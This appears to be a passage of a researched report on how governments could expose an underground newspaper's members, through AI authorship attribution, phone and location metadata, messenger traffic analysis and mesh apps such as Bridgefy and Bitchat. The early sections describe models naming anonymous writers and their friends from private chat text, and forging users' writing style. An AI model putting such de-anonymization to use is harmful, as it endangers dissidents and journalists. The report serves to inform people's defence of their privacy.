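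Someone with little writing online may still expose her friends. Piper gave Claude some private chat messages by a friend who fits that description, and it named two other people from the same chat channel, both close friends of the writer. With other passages, it named more mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from their social circles. Claude's answers were wrong about the author, but they might help an investigator who is trying to identify a group.

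Models are also becoming able to identify less familiar writers. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on slightly familiar Reddit accounts and from zero to about 8% on unfamiliar ones. There were only 19 slightly familiar accounts, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but they fit Piper's prediction that models will need less and less public writing. People can't protect themselves by deleting what they have published, because existing models have already been trained on it.

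### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English texts. *AuthBench* (2026) introduces a large multilingual collection for such tests and reports that earlier collections rarely combined several languages with a wide range of genres and text lengths.

Miralles-González and colleagues tested how well models could identify the author of a piece of fan fiction from a fixed list. Their best model was right 80% of the time in English, 74% in Spanish, 62% in Italian, 55% in French and 52% in Polish. Size helped a great deal, as a smaller model from the same family was right only 30% of the time in Polish. Even the best model was far smaller than today's commercial models, so the gap between languages may narrow as models improve.

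In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi reports that Claude named him about half the time from two short messages he had translated from Finnish. Translation had removed much of his style, but few Finns would have written messages with this content. Both discussed experiments on AI models, and one mentioned a list of about 20 Finns.

None of these tests covers Persian, Burmese or Uyghur. Models have probably been trained on less text in those languages, which should make their writers harder to recognise. But fewer people publish in them than in English, so an investigator would have fewer candidates.

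### How well rewriting works

In February 2026, Zhang and Zhang tested whether rewriting English news articles could hide who wrote them. Their attacker compared measurements such as sentence length and vocabulary and asked an LLM to judge how similar the texts were.

In one version, the police suspect one journalist and have 500 of that journalist's earlier articles for comparison. In the other, they have no suspect and search a database of journalists. For plain paraphrase, a model reworded the article. For guided rewriting, it also received a list of the writing habits that had identified the author.

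| | Checking one suspect (F1 score) | Searching without a suspect (author among top three guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrasing hid most writers from a general search but did little to protect a journalist who was already under suspicion. Half of the articles used to test the second case were by the suspect, and after guided rewriting the attack identified them with close to chance accuracy. However, the attack used GPT-4.1, which is far weaker than current models.

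*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with guided rewriting against software trained to tell a few authors apart. The rewriting cut the software's F1 score, where 100 is perfect, from 66 to 26 for ten bloggers and from 77 to 21 for nine online reviewers. Plain paraphrasing cut the scores to 37 and 29. But when the attacker retrained the software on rewritten reviews, its score rose from 21 to 35. Random guessing among nine people would score about 11, so the rewritten reviews still contained some clues to who wrote them.

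Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against a much stronger attacker, Opus 5.5. Rewriting reduced its accuracy at identifying writers from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a set of unpublished peer reviews. Rewriting protected very well-known authors less. Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 32 out of 34 of their stories before rewriting and about 28 after.

These results make rewriting look useful for people whom a model knows slightly, and unreliable for anyone famous or already under suspicion.

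### The facts that remain

A good paraphrase changes the style but keeps the facts. Suppose the columnist reports that her hospital's children's ward ran out of oxygen one Tuesday night. A model can change every sentence, but the article will still identify the ward and the night, so the police can ask for the list of staff on duty. If the model leaves those details out, readers learn only that some hospital had a shortage at some point.

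Khan and colleagues' results suggested that their attacker was also using the texts' subject matter. Rewriting is therefore a weaker defence against the fact-based matching that Lermen and colleagues studied than against stylometry. Somebody has to decide which facts the story doesn't need, and a writer may not know which of them an investigator could look up.

### What rewriting costs in voice and trust

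Rewriting can also spoil the prose. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a blogger's mention of an article on "human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns". The rewrite keeps the general sense but loses the joke, and with it the reason to read this blogger instead of another. That loss would matter a good deal to a newspaper that depends on an angry or funny columnist.

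Others can often tell that a model helped write a text. In a small sample tested by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognised 81% of texts in which AI had written or reworded a person's ideas. Being noticed may not be dangerous, because AI prose is now common. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web in August 2026. But readers who notice may wonder whether a witness or the interior ministry wrote the article.

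The ministry could make this worse by forging articles. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. For 45% of the users it already knew well and could identify from real comments, at least one imitation convinced the same model. This doesn't show whether the imitations would convince a human reader. Forgery is even easier if every article in the newspaper sounds like the same chatbot.

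Models are worse at imitating unfamiliar writers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models samples of people's product reviews and found that most did poorly at reproducing an individual's style. Using a model to imitate someone else's writing may therefore be a poor disguise. If it works, it could also lead the police to suspect that person.

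Finally, a writer who asks a commercial chatbot to rewrite her draft shows the company the original. Piper concluded from her own tests that Claude could recognise her within a few exchanges. Khan and colleagues used models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so a writer doesn't have to share her draft with a company, but those models write less well.

### Groups that never post publicly

A group that communicates only through encrypted messages leaves very little for these methods to analyze. The police have no pamphlet to submit to a model and no account history to search. But if they seize a phone or an informer hands over the chat, they will have plenty of text, and probably a short list of people who might have written it.

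Even so, they would need something to compare it with. For people who have published nothing, the state might use job applications, school essays or letters to officials. In Zhang and Zhang's test with one suspect, ten earlier articles gave an F1 score of 0.674, compared with 0.827 for 500. A few letters might therefore support a suspicion without proving much, although a stronger model could learn more from them.

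Of the newspaper's twenty members, the columnist is most at risk. If she blogged under her own name for years before taking a pen name, a model may already be able to recognize her style. A colleague who has only written under a pen name is safer, as long as the articles don't reveal too much about the author's life. The printer and the courier may never have written anything public, in which case the police would have to find them through whom they call and where they go.

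## Can contact and location records expose a group?

The newspaper's printer and courier have published nothing, but both carry phones. Their phone operator records the two numbers, time and length of each call and text, and knows roughly where each phone has been. An analyst can draw these calls and texts as a graph, in which each phone is a point and a line joins any two phones that have been in contact. Social-graph inference means working out relationships, groups or identities from such patterns.

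### What the graph shows without any content

The newspaper's 20 members can form 190 pairs. If 60 of those pairs phone each other, nearly a third of the possible links exist. In a city of a million people with 50 contacts each, two people picked at random have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being linked. Software can therefore find clusters, which are groups of phones with many links among them and few to other phones, without analyzing what anyone says.

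The graph also shows bridges between clusters. If only the courier is in touch with both the writers and the print shop, the courier's phone is the only link between the two groups. Police who want to disrupt the newspaper with a single arrest might choose the courier over the editor. Sudden changes in activity can also be informative, such as when calls among the members triple the night before each issue or all twenty phones go quiet on the day the police arrest somebody.

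A group that keeps to itself can be especially visible in contact records. Suppose twenty members buy separate phones and use them only to call each other. Most people's phones also connect them to a mother, a dentist and a bank, so twenty phones with no outside contacts stand out as an isolated cluster. The new phones may hide the members' names, but they make the group easier to notice.

On their ordinary phones, the members look more like everyone else. Families, football teams, hospital shifts and congregations also form tight clusters, and members of a choir call each other more before a concert and less in the summer. The contact graph can show that twenty people are coordinating, but not whether they are producing a newspaper or preparing a concert.

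### Putting names to numbers

Phone records often contain numbers without names, which officials have cited as a reason to protect them less strictly than the content of calls. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested whether such numbers can be identified, using records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from more than 800 volunteers. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016), they matched 82% of phone numbers to an identity by combining free automated searches with manual ones and a commercial database. They also worked out the home city of 57% of the volunteers, mostly from the businesses those volunteers called.

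Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes a participant whose phone records showed calls to a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this person probably had an irregular heartbeat. A dissident's calls to a lawyer, a printer's supplier and a foreign newspaper could reveal just as much.

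The researchers also estimated how many people an investigation would reach from one phone. At the time, the US National Security Agency could examine everyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts. That came to roughly 25,000 people, even after the researchers excluded national hubs, which are phone numbers that link a huge number of strangers.

Narrowing the search from a city of a million to 25,000 people helps the police a great deal. Across the whole city, about 0.4% of the people the automated test flagged were members of the newspaper. If all nineteen other members are among the 25,000, the test would flag about 17 of them and 125 outsiders, so about 12% of the people flagged would be members. The real figure would probably be lower, because the outsiders include the members' cousins and colleagues, whose records are the most likely to resemble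 a member's.

### Recognising people by the company they keep

Companies that share or store contact records often replace each name or number with a code. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) showed that the pattern of connections can still reveal who people are. An observer who knows who a few of the coded people are can use their shared friends to help identify more people, and then use those people to help identify others.

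*An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) reports a test of de-anonymization on a network of 224,000 Twitter users and one of 3.3 million Flickr users. Of the people with accounts on both, the method identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unidentified. About 72% of the identifications it made of these people were therefore correct. These percentages give extra weight to people with many connections, so they are a weaker guide to how well the method identifies people with few.

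To start, the method needed 30 to 150 known people in networks of 100,000 to a million members. A government might learn that many identities from seized phones, but a group of twenty would not supply them by itself. A later paper, *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014), presents a trained classifier that doesn't need a critical mass of known people, though its comparison with the older method used two overlapping networks generated from the same Flickr data.

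Neural networks made a much larger difference with phone records. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) studied 43,606 customers of a mobile operator over 35 weeks. They gave their software one week of a known person's calls and texts and used it to search for the same person in coded records from an earlier week. The contacts' codes had changed too, so the software had to rely on habits, such as how often someone calls, how quickly they reply and how they divide their attention among their contacts.

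| What the attacker has for the known person | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top 10 | Right person in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Their contacts' calls and texts as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |
| One step further out | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% |

A random guess would be right one time in 43,606. The best earlier method, from 2014, put the right person first 0.3% of the time when it also had the contacts' records. It reached 8.3% when Creţu and colleagues gave it their measurements of people's habits, so most of the improvement came from the neural network. This is some of the clearest evidence that machine learning can find information in metadata that older software could not.

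Habits also last long enough for the software to sometimes identify a person from two sets of records made 20 weeks apart. It ranked the right person first 24.3% of the time if it had the contacts' records, and 5.8% of the time if it had only the person's own. It did worse in weeks with a national holiday, when people break their routines. When the attacker had the contacts' records, using sixteen weeks of data about the known person instead of one raised the share of correct first choices from 52.4% to 66%.

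Replacing every phone in a group on the same day may therefore not stop its members from being identified again if they keep calling each other in the same pattern. However, Creţu and colleagues studied ordinary customers who weren't trying to change their habits. The person they were looking for was also always in the records, whereas a dissident might have stopped using a phone altogether.

The team got a similar result for meetings in person. In four weeks of Bluetooth signals between the phones of 587 university students, the software ranked the right student first 26.4% of the time using only that student's direct encounters. Contact-tracing apps collected this kind of data during the Covid-19 pandemic, often with changing codes meant to protect users' privacy.

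### Four places and times

Location records single people out even more easily. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied 1.5 million people over fifteen months and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. The records gave each person's location once an hour, and only as precisely as the nearest phone mast.

Making location records less precise does little to hide the people in them. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of people who can be singled out falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making records ten times as coarse would reduce that share by only about a fifth.

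The share of people whom a few location points can single out varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that extra points never raised the share much above 80%. Frequent callers made up only 37% of the city's mobile users, and people who seldom used their phones left fewer points to match.

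A unique location record doesn't include a name, so to match it to a person, the police need to know from another source where that person was on four occasions. An informer could easily supply that for the newspaper's editor, who might have attended a lecture, a funeral and two meetings. The operator's records would then probably show which phone was at all four, and everywhere else that phone had been. But if the police don't already suspect the editor, they won't have four known locations to check against the records.

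People's movements are also predictable enough to identify them later. In *Expanding the attack surface*, software that had learned people's location habits lost less than one percentage point of accuracy for each week between the data it learned from and the data it was tested on. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* extends the idea to web browsing and needs much less observation time. It checks whether a short "fingerprint" stays the same across two halves of a person's browsing history. With ten hours of browsing, the shortest fingerprint matched for 60% of people and the longest for 90%. With two hours, the longest still matched for 65%. An internet provider might therefore recognise a customer's browsing habits within a day, although they don't show whom the customer knows.

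### What a messenger's operator can see

If the members switch from phone calls to an encrypted messenger, the phone operator no longer sees which of them talk to each other, but the messenger's operator may. *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the major services send messages through their own central servers, where the company can also see who belongs to which channel.

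Signal tries to avoid learning who sends each message. Its "sealed sender" feature puts the sender's name inside the encrypted part of the message, so Signal learns only who the message is for. *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) showed that this protects a single message much better than a conversation.

The weakness comes from delivery receipts. When Anna's message arrives, Boris's phone automatically sends a receipt, which appears on her screen as a second check mark. The server can't see who sent the receipt, but it can see that Anna received something just after Boris did. When both phones were online, the median time between sending a message and getting the receipt was about 1.5 seconds. Many other people receive something in that short interval, but only Anna does almost every time. This disclosure attack is like the one that finds Anna's contacts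 in a mixnet, but it takes far less time because the replies come so quickly.

In the most basic simulation, the server could pick out Anna after fewer than ten messages. Other conversations at the same time delayed this but didn't prevent it. Using Tor or a VPN wouldn't help, because the attack relies on which accounts receive messages, not on internet addresses.

Only Signal, or someone who had compromised or compelled it, could do this. Martiny and colleagues didn't believe that anyone was doing so, and they stressed that other messengers didn't try to hide the sender. A dissident whose own government has no power over Signal is therefore better off than one who uses a local messenger that cooperates with the police.

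Martiny and colleagues proposed that users receive replies at temporary anonymous mailboxes instead of their permanent accounts. They estimated that the extra cryptography for the most elaborate version would cost Signal about $40 a month to support ten million new mailboxes a day. Signal acknowledged their report. Two years later, Brigham and Hopper (2023) wrote in *Poster* that users still couldn't turn off delivery receipts.

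Brigham and Hopper extended the attack to groups. When Boris posts in a group chat, every member receives the message at nearly the same moment, and he then gets a burst of receipts back. The people who repeatedly receive a message just before such a burst are probably the other members.

They give a formula for how quickly this works. If the service has m users, Boris's group has g other members, and the server observes n of his posts, the chance that all g members rank above everyone else is at least 1 − mg/Cⁿ. C depends on how much more likely a member is to receive something when Boris posts than at other times. For the newspaper's nineteen other members on a service with a million users, about 81 posts would give at least a 95% chance of finding all nineteen. This assumes that a member always receives Boris's posts but has only a 1% chance of receiving something in any other interval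 of that length. With a hundred million users, it would take about 100 posts, so having a hundred times as many users protects the group for only about nineteen more posts.

This theorem has not yet been tested. It requires the server to start with Boris, and it assumes that everyone is online, that Boris belongs to only one group and that each interval is independent of the others. Real people break all three assumptions, and someone in six busy group chats would be harder to match to a particular group.

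### Group chats seen from the network

An internet provider can search for a group's members without the messaging app's help. Bahramali and colleagues studied channels on Telegram, WhatsApp and Signal, where a photo or a long message produces a burst of encrypted data of about the same size for every recipient. If the provider knows when a channel's messages were sent and how large they were, it can look for customers whose traffic shows the same bursts.

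From 15 minutes of Telegram traffic, the software identified a channel's administrator with 94% accuracy and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other people. An hour of traffic reduced the false alarms to one in 20,000. In a city with a million monitored users, these rates would produce about 1,000 false alarms after 15 minutes and 50 after an hour. The police could watch everybody for 15 minutes and then keep watching only those flagged.

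Conventional statistics did better than deep learning here. Bahramali and colleagues explain that neural networks have an advantage when the noise in the traffic keeps changing, as it does in Tor, but messaging apps deliver messages much more predictably. More capable AI may therefore add little to this attack, which already works well without it.

The method's main limitation is that the observer needs to know the channel's traffic in advance. Anyone can join a public channel and record when messages appear, and an informer can do so in a private one. But the police would have no pattern to look for if a closed group were unknown to them. The users also have to be on networks that the observer can monitor, so members abroad would usually escape detection.

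Hiding the traffic helped only partly. When users sent their messages through a VPN and browsed the web at the same time, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. Adding 17% more data as cover traffic brought it down to 62%. The researchers released a free tool that adds this protection without the cooperation of the company that runs the messaging app, but argued that companies should build it into their apps because many users find add-ons too inconvenient.

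In March 2024, WhatsApp's security team warned colleagues that governments could use traffic patterns to work out who was talking to whom, according to The Intercept's *This Undisclosed WhatsApp Vulnerability Lets Governments See Who You Message* (2024). The team said the method required everyone in the conversation to be on the same network and in the same country or "treaty jurisdiction". Some staff feared that Israel was using it to choose targets in Gaza, but their fear is weak evidence that it was. When The Intercept asked what WhatsApp had done to resist such attacks, a spokesperson for its owner, Meta, referred to the company's record of fixing problems and named no specific change.

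Messaging apps differ in how much traffic they produce. *An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (Karyotakis, Proestakis and Talos, 2026) found that Meta's Messenger communicated constantly in the background, while Signal was the least active of the three apps compared. Signal also asked for the fewest sensitive permissions, which limits what it could collect. But having less background traffic doesn't disguise the bursts that do occur, and the paper didn't test whether it makes them easier to spot.

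A stranger who knows someone's phone number can learn about their routine through a messaging app. Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that an outsider could make phones running WhatsApp or Signal return delivery receipts without the owner noticing, and could use the timing of those receipts to build a detailed profile of the owner's activity. This does not reveal the owner's contacts.

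Phone numbers can also link a pseudonymous account to a person. Bahramali and colleagues mention unconfirmed reports that the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong tried to identify protesters through a Telegram feature that matched phone numbers to accounts. Telegram promised an update that would let users hide their numbers. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how researchers checked 63 billion possible phone numbers and found about three billion WhatsApp accounts. Being one of three billion WhatsApp users is hardly suspicious, but the same kind of search on a messenger used mainly by dissidents would put the people it found at much greater risk.

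### Location records for sale

Governments can find out where people go without a phone operator, because many apps collect their users' locations and some pass them on through the advertising business. Before showing an advertisement, an app may send details about the user to an automated auction, where companies bid for the space. Other apps contain code from outside firms that collects locations directly. Brokers gather and sell this data, usually under an advertising ID (a code assigned to the phone) instead of a name.

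The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation, investigated this trade in 2026. CPJ's *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* describes how Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo got a free sample of location data from an American broker. The sample contained about 100 million locations from a million devices over two weeks in 2025. Baudoux and his colleagues could identify people in it, and he found the movements of a colleague at the newspaper.

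That sample averages about 100 locations per device, or seven a day, although some phones surely produced many more than others. De Montjoye and colleagues needed four locations to single out most people. A phone's owner can often be named from a home address, because few people spend their nights at a given address and their days at a particular newspaper.

Another free sample showed the home and regular destinations of Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist who lives in exile in Berlin. People had followed and threatened her there, and she worried that the Egyptian authorities had used such data to find her, though nobody has shown that they did. The embassy didn't answer CPJ's questions, and this kind of tracking leaves no trace on the phone, so victims have little chance of proving it.

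Governments buy the data. Citizen Lab found that Hungarian intelligence, the police in El Salvador, and American military and law enforcement agencies have been customers of Webloc, which tracks phones using data from apps and advertising. Penlink, which sells Webloc, disputed the findings. It says that its suppliers obtain users' consent, that it vets foreign customers, and that its licence forbids human rights abuses.

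According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apps reveal your location to advertisers — and federal agents*, the news site 404 Media obtained a Department of Homeland Security record showing that US Customs and Border Protection had bought location data. The data came from advertising auctions and from code in "tens of thousands of apps". The digital-rights group EFF describes this as tracking people without a warrant. A bill before Congress would bar the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

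Purchased data can be poor, however. Joseph Cox, a co-founder of 404 Media who has reported on the trade for years, told CPJ that it sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning before anyone can use it. A person who uses few apps, or denies them access to the phone's location, may hardly appear in it.

Gaps in location records protect a group less well than they protect one person. Suppose each of the newspaper's twenty members has only a 5% chance of leaving a location record during any meeting. The chance that at least two of them appear together is about 26% at a single meeting, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten meetings is 95%. But two phones at the same address might belong to neighbours, so the buyer would need a reason to care about that building or one of those people.

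A small amount of data can be enough to reveal that two people have met. Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers security, described meeting a source who worked at a company that analyses contact and location records. The source panicked and stopped talking to him after realising that both their phones could be in the company's records, and that the company could probably work out that they had met.

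### Following a known member or finding an unknown group

Nearly all this evidence concerns an observer who already knows where to begin. The attacker in Creţu and colleagues' paper holds records about a particular person, and the server in Brigham and Hopper's paper starts with Boris. The observer in Bahramali and colleagues' paper knows which channel to look for. The journalists who searched the brokers' samples recognised people by addresses or workplaces they could check.

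Under those conditions, the case against the newspaper is strong. Once the police have one member's phone number, they can list that person's contacts, see which of them talk to each other, and check who was in the same place on the evenings before an issue came out. They will still have to tell members from relatives, but they can do that by questioning people or searching phones.

None of these studies tested the separate problem of finding a group that nobody has reported. A government that can intercept every mobile network in the country, as the system in Mali was meant to do, might have the whole contact graph and still not know which cluster matters. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that machine learning has inherent performance limits that reduce the security it provides when states use it for mass surveillance.

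Searching for groups instead of individuals would improve the police's odds somewhat. If the city has 5,000 clusters of about twenty people, the newspaper is one cluster in 5,000, whereas its members are one in 50,000 residents. A test that had a 90% chance of flagging the newspaper and wrongly flagged 1% of the other clusters would accuse about 50 harmless groups, or 1,000 people. A determined police force could investigate 50 groups. But the 1% is only an assumption, and it would be hard to achieve if choirs and football teams look like dissidents in the records.

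A group of phones that call only each other would be easier to find, because the police could search for that pattern without examples of what a dissident group looks like. But drug dealers and people having affairs may also keep separate phones, so the police couldn't tell from the pattern alone that they had found a newspaper.

Researchers could test discovery directly by running software on a city's real phone records to see whether it finds certain groups without a starting name. They would need those groups' consent and would have to know who belonged to them. They should also report how many harmless groups the software flagged. If it found most of the consenting groups and only a handful of others, ordinary phone records would be dangerous even to people whom no informer had mentioned.

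## Do offline and mesh networks escape surveillance?

The newspaper's twenty members could keep their contacts out of the phone operator's records by sending messages directly between phones or by communicating without phones.

### How a message crosses a crowd

Mesh apps send messages over Bluetooth, the short-range radio that phones use for headphones. *Cost of Access*, Azim's account of an internet shutdown in Delhi, puts the range of one Bluetooth link at roughly 100 metres in good conditions. If Boris is farther from Anna than that, the phones between them can relay her message. Bitchat, one of the newest of these apps, uses a method that *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) calls "Epidemic-like", since copies spread from phone to phone. A Bitchat message stops after seven hops, so it travels at most 700 metres if each hop covers 100.

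A mesh network needs many users close together. Suppose phones have a range of 100 metres and a city of a million people covers 500 square kilometres. A user then has about 63 people in range, and if one resident in a thousand runs the app, usually none of those 63 will have it. Scattered phones form one large network only if each has, on average, four or five others in range, so about 7% of residents, or 70,000 people, would have to run the app at the same time. In a square with 20,000 protesters on ten hectares, 200 users would be more than enough.

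However, mesh networks can struggle in crowds. Lantern, a site that summarises research on censorship, reports that in simulations for *Amigo* (2025), earlier mesh systems failed to provide efficient private group messaging when people moved around, links kept breaking and many phones competed for the same radio frequencies.

According to Indian media reports that Azim mentions, the Delhi police found the messages hard to intercept by their usual methods because no phone company carried them. But a phone still connected to the mobile network keeps producing location records, whatever app its owner is using.

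A mesh network also lets new observers, including the police, detect nearby phones, because a phone has to announce itself by radio before others can connect to it. The project description in bitchat, one copy of Bitchat's code, says that each device has a persistent identifier and that a nearby radio can observe some metadata. An apparently older description, preserved on Gitpedia, promised "no persistent identifiers". If the police record the same identifier at a march on Monday and outside an apartment on Thursday, they know that one phone was at both, even if they can't read its messages. They would still need something else, such as an arrest, to learn whose phone it is.

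A radio signal also reveals its sender's approximate location. In the packed square, Anna might be one of dozens of users within range of a receiver. At home she is probably the only one, so her anonymity set could contain only her.

The strangers who relay messages are another risk. In Rangzen, an earlier system for spreading anonymous public messages, an adversary who singles out one user can determine what that user is sending, according to *FoSAM*. FireChat, an app that protesters used in several countries, attached a lasting user ID to every message, according to Lantern's summary of another 2025 paper. *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) found that researchers had paid relatively little attention to building mesh networks with strong privacy guarantees.

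### Bridgefy's repairs

Bridgefy's developers designed it mainly for sports events and other places where many phones overload the network. They also promoted it for protests, including those in Hong Kong, Iran and Myanmar.

*Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021) found that an adversary could track users of the mesh messaging app Bridgefy, map who was in contact with whom, read their messages and impersonate any user to any other. The adversary could also shut down the whole network with a single malicious message.

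The company had heard of these findings in 2020 and responded by adopting the Signal protocol, the well-tested encryption behind the Signal app. It then went back to advertising Bridgefy to people at high risk. It also encrypted all traffic, including the metadata, with one key for the entire network. That doesn't keep out a police officer who installs the app, since the officer's copy has the key too.

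In *Breaking Bridgefy, again*, Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson examined an April 2021 version of Bridgefy and could still track users and impersonate them in the public channel. They could also read some private messages, because of a mistake in how Bridgefy had integrated the Signal protocol, not in the protocol itself. The company declined to publicise the problems, saying this might endanger its users, but promised to stop using the term "end-to-end" in its posts. A new version in August 2021 stopped the attack on private messages. In February 2022, the researchers still didn't know how far the company had got in fixing a separate flaw in its public messages.

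Bridgefy then let seven outside auditors examine its code, which they did for 56 working days in December 2022 and January 2023. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* lists 16 vulnerabilities, four of them critical. The auditors found nothing wrong with how Bridgefy now used the Signal protocol. They reported that the company had completely fixed at least two of the critical flaws and partly fixed another. Bridgefy (2023) wrote that it had made "significant changes" and planned more.

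For a dissident group, the most telling finding is that Bridgefy, which can also send messages over the internet, kept message metadata in a server database, which the auditors urged the company to get rid of. People had chosen the app because they thought it kept no central records. Finn adds, in a guide for Reporters Without Borders, that new users have to register, which could be a risk for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

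### Briar and Bitchat

Briar relies much less on strangers. Its users exchange messages directly over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi when they are nearby, and through Tor when they have internet access. According to heise online's *Bitchat is Jack Dorsey's internet-free messaging app*, Briar can also send messages as files on a storage device that somebody carries to the recipient.

With Briar, a private message from Anna doesn't need to pass through unknown phones, but without the internet, her phone or a storage device has to reach Boris. The group loses much of a mesh's reach, but fewer phones handle its messages. The Open Technology Fund (2024) set out a planned test of Briar's apps, protocols and cryptography, lasting 24 to 26 working days. Such testing can find mistakes in the software, but a phone using Bluetooth still gives off a signal, however good the software is.

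Bitchat went public much earlier in its development. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released it in July 2025, and the security researcher Alex Radocea soon found that he could impersonate other users. After the launch, the developers added a warning to "not rely on its security whatsoever until it has been reviewed", according to Futurism.

Trail of Bits' *Building secure messaging is hard* (2025) also describes the flaws as serious but calls some of the criticism unfair. Dorsey had published the code so that others could check it, and his team fixed one bug in less than four hours. Within days he had replaced Bitchat's home-made encryption with Noise, an established framework.

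The security group BARGHEST examined Bitchat again in January 2026 and found one serious problem, which affected only iPhones. Someone nearby could insert forged messages that other phones would then spread automatically. The developers released a fix the day they learned of it. BARGHEST found no other important flaws, but it was looking for ways to disrupt the network, so its review provides little evidence about whether the police can follow a phone by its identifier.

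### Downloads and actual use

Companies and journalists often measure the success of these apps by downloads, but a person may install one in a panic and never find anyone in range. Bridgefy's developers reported 6.5 million downloads in all, and Royal Holloway, the university where some of the app's critics worked, reported more than a million in Myanmar after the 2021 coup. Albrecht and colleagues judged that protesters' real use of Bridgefy was "somewhat limited".

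Bitchat's numbers need the same caution. Bitcoin Magazine reports nearly 50,000 downloads in Nepal on one day of unrest in September 2025, but the figure came from one of the app's developers, who goes by Calle. News reports cited in *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* do say that protesters there used the app. Uganda's communications regulator vowed in January 2026 to counter Bitchat, but ForkLog shows only that many people there searched for it.

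In Iran that month, people turned to Noghteha, a local version of Bitchat. *Breaking The Blackout* reports over 70,000 downloads from Google's store in three days, before the government cut the internet. The number of copies may be higher, because people could pass the app from phone to phone. Its developer didn't publish all the code, probably for fear that the regime would spread doctored versions, but Calle worried about asking protesters to trust software that nobody could inspect, according to Bitcoin Magazine. 7ASecurity (2026) has since reviewed the code and verified fixes in the next version.

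The best evidence that protesters use mesh networks comes from Delhi, where the government suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of a student protest about examination irregularities in July 2026. Several students told Azim that they had used Bitchat to find friends, say where the police were standing and call for an ambulance. One stressed that it worked only when enough people at the protest had the app.

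People in India downloaded Bitchat about 65,000 times in the week to 24 July, but many of them were surely never near the protest. The interviews show that the app can work in a crowd, but not how many messages arrived or whether it can hide anything. News about a police barricade is useful because everyone can read it, including the police, whereas twenty people planning an underground newspaper need to keep their messages to themselves.

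Bitchat has no operator, but it still relies on companies for distribution. The Indian authorities ordered GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down Bitchat's code. In their notice, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Protesters Use Bitchat to Bypass Internet Shutdown; Govt Seeks Takedown* (2026), they objected that the app lets people communicate "despite legally imposed restrictions". By October the app was also gone from Apple's and Google's stores in India. Downes (2026) remarks in *bitchat* that the phone itself is a controlled platform. Installed copies can still exchange messages, but iPhone users got the January fix through Apple's store, and Indian users may not get the next one.

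### What Hong Kong's protesters relied on

Hong Kong's protesters faced a capable police force in 2019. Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues interviewed eleven of them between December 2019 and July 2020 for *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021). Most had heard of Bridgefy, but none had got it to work.

The Hong Kong protesters mostly used Telegram, followed by WhatsApp. Signal encrypts group chats more strongly than Telegram does, but at the time it showed users' phone numbers to their contacts, and protesters who covered their faces didn't want to share their numbers. They also wanted to be able to delete messages from other people's phones, which Signal didn't then allow. One participant wrongly believed that Telegram could encrypt group chats end to end. The groups depended on Telegram's servers being beyond the reach of the Hong Kong police.

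Protesters treated large and small groups differently. Some Telegram groups had up to 50,000 members, who voted on where to go next, and everyone interviewed assumed that the police were reading the messages. This mattered less because the crowd had often moved before the police could use what they read.

Sensitive plans went to groups of five to thirty people. Before letting a newcomer join the chat, members typically met them in person and then worked alongside them at several protests, which could take months. When they badly needed help, some groups accepted a person whom only one member knew.

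Small groups are less likely to include an undercover officer by chance. If one protester in 1,000 is an undercover officer, a group of twenty chosen at random has a 2% chance of including one, and a group of 2,000 has an 86% chance. But officers don't join at random, so the risk is higher for a small group that interests the police. One volunteer scheme that drove protesters home checked its drivers' licences, but undercover officers still got in as drivers and made arrests.

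One participant described a "conflict between trust and anonymity". In 2014, protesters looked up newcomers on Facebook. By 2019, most protesters used pseudonyms, so they had to meet in person to find out whom they were dealing with. Those meetings helped protect the group from informers but exposed the protesters' faces and locations.

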